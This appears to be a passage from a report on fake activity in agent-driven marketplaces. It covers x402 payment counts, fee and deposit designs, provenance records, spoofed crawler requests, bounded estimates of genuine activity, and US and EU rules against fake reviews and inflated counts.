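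A flat fee burdens small honest purchases most. At a tenth of a cent per payment, the x402 service lnpay would have paid about $31,600 for its 31.6 million payments, more than four times what those payments actually cost it. A farm's agent that bought a one-cent forecast every ten minutes would pay 14 cents more a day, a 10% increase. A 1% fee would cost the farm less than 2 cents a day, but it would cost lnpay only about $4,200.

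Honest users get a deposit back unless a test wrongly flags them, so the deposit's fairness depends on the test's accuracy. Suppose the weather directory takes a $4 deposit from each account and keeps it if its test flags the account. If the test catches 95% of false accounts and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, a false account loses $3.80 on average and an honest one loses 20 cents. If the test instead detects automation and flags half of the honest agents, an honest account loses $2 on average.

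Rate limits do little if one party can open more accounts. In Porcelli's scheme, a website could enforce them per person. If a site allows each token a two-hour visit at 100 pages an hour, someone with ten tokens could fetch at most 10 × 100 × 2 = 2,000 pages before the tokens expired. Most people would never notice this limit, but it would restrict a researcher archiving the site.

### Better evidence and different rewards

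Many shops accept ratings only from accounts that bought the product, which helps if buying is expensive for the seller's own accounts. Suppose a seller buys its own $10 product through a marketplace that keeps 15%. Each fake rating then costs the seller $1.50. If the marketplace charges nothing, the seller gets all of its money back and the purchase proves very little. Ling and colleagues suggest also looking for confirmation from outside the payment system that somebody delivered the service. This confirmation would have to come from a party the seller doesn't control.

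Provenance records could reveal when honest agents copy one another. If the four hundred agents that recommended Brolly had each recorded the same blogger's note as their source, the directory could have counted their recommendations as one test. A signed record shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be false. Porcelli's scheme includes a badge showing that a person vouches for a website, but Porcelli notes that the badge does not prove that the person wrote the content or that the content is honest.

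Platforms can also stop rewarding raw counts. On 25 October 2025, daily x402 payments rose by about 1.46 million with the launch of PING, a crypto token that people could get by making such payments. The announcement of a second version of x402 that December had no visible effect on the count. Ling and colleagues conclude that the count measures the incentive to make payments, not adoption.

A platform could instead rank services by the money that reaches independent sellers, or prediction markets by open interest. Operators would then try to raise those figures too, so the new measure helps only if raising it costs more than the reward.

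### Reporting a range

Researchers who cannot classify every case can report how much activity they have shown to be genuine and how much they have shown to be false. The true amount of genuine activity lies between the amount shown to be genuine and the total minus the amount shown to be false.

Forrester sorted web requests into verified, spoofed and unverifiable. Of 20 requests in the name of Common Crawl's crawler, the automatic check verified none, classed four as spoofed and left 16 unverifiable. On that check alone, between 0 and 80% of the requests could have been genuine. Forrester then looked up who owned the addresses and whether Common Crawl had ever saved the site, and concluded that all 20 were fake.

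The reliability of a range depends on the proof for both its lower and upper bounds. Of 36 requests sent under the name of Perplexity's crawler, 24 came from addresses that the company had not published. But Perplexity reportedly also uses unlisted addresses, so those 24 could be genuine. The only firm conclusion is that at least a third of the requests were genuine.

A wide range can still settle some questions. Ling and colleagues' range for genuine x402 spending on the Base blockchain over 280 days ends at $20.3 million, so an investor who required at least $30 million could rule Base out. An investor whose threshold was $1 million would need better evidence.

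### What the law prohibits

In March 2021 the CFTC ordered the crypto exchange Coinbase to pay $6.5 million over misleading volume figures and an employee's wash trades, which US law bans. The CFTC found that two of Coinbase's own trading programs had at times filled each other's orders, which added to the volume the exchange reported to the public.

For reviews and social media, the main US law is a rule from the consumer-protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), published on 22 August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It prohibits writing, buying or selling fake reviews. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators*, it also bans buying or selling fake followers, views, plays, likes and similar counts if the buyer or seller knew or should have known they were fake, and if they can be used to misrepresent someone's influence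 for a commercial purpose. The FTC says advertising agencies and review brokers can be liable too.

The rule's definition of a fake count includes any count that bots generate, so it is unclear how a court would treat a "like" from an agent acting for a real customer. Payment totals and package downloads probably fall outside this part of the rule, which concerns influence on social media.

Public enforcement of the rule started slowly. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the FTC took the first public step on 22 December 2025, when it wrote to ten companies it did not name. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* gave recipients five business days to describe how they would comply. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the US government has since sought civil penalties in court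 from Premium Home Service.

KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation. If a court treated each fake review as a violation and imposed the maximum, a one-in-10,000 chance of being caught would add more than $5 to the expected cost of each review.

EU law puts more of the burden on platforms and shops. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a shop may not claim that its reviews come from real customers unless it takes reasonable steps to check, and nobody may commission false reviews or endorsements to promote a product. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation prohibits trades that give misleading signals about demand for a crypto-asset. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120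 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because anyone could buy the blue checkmark that X presented as a sign of verification.
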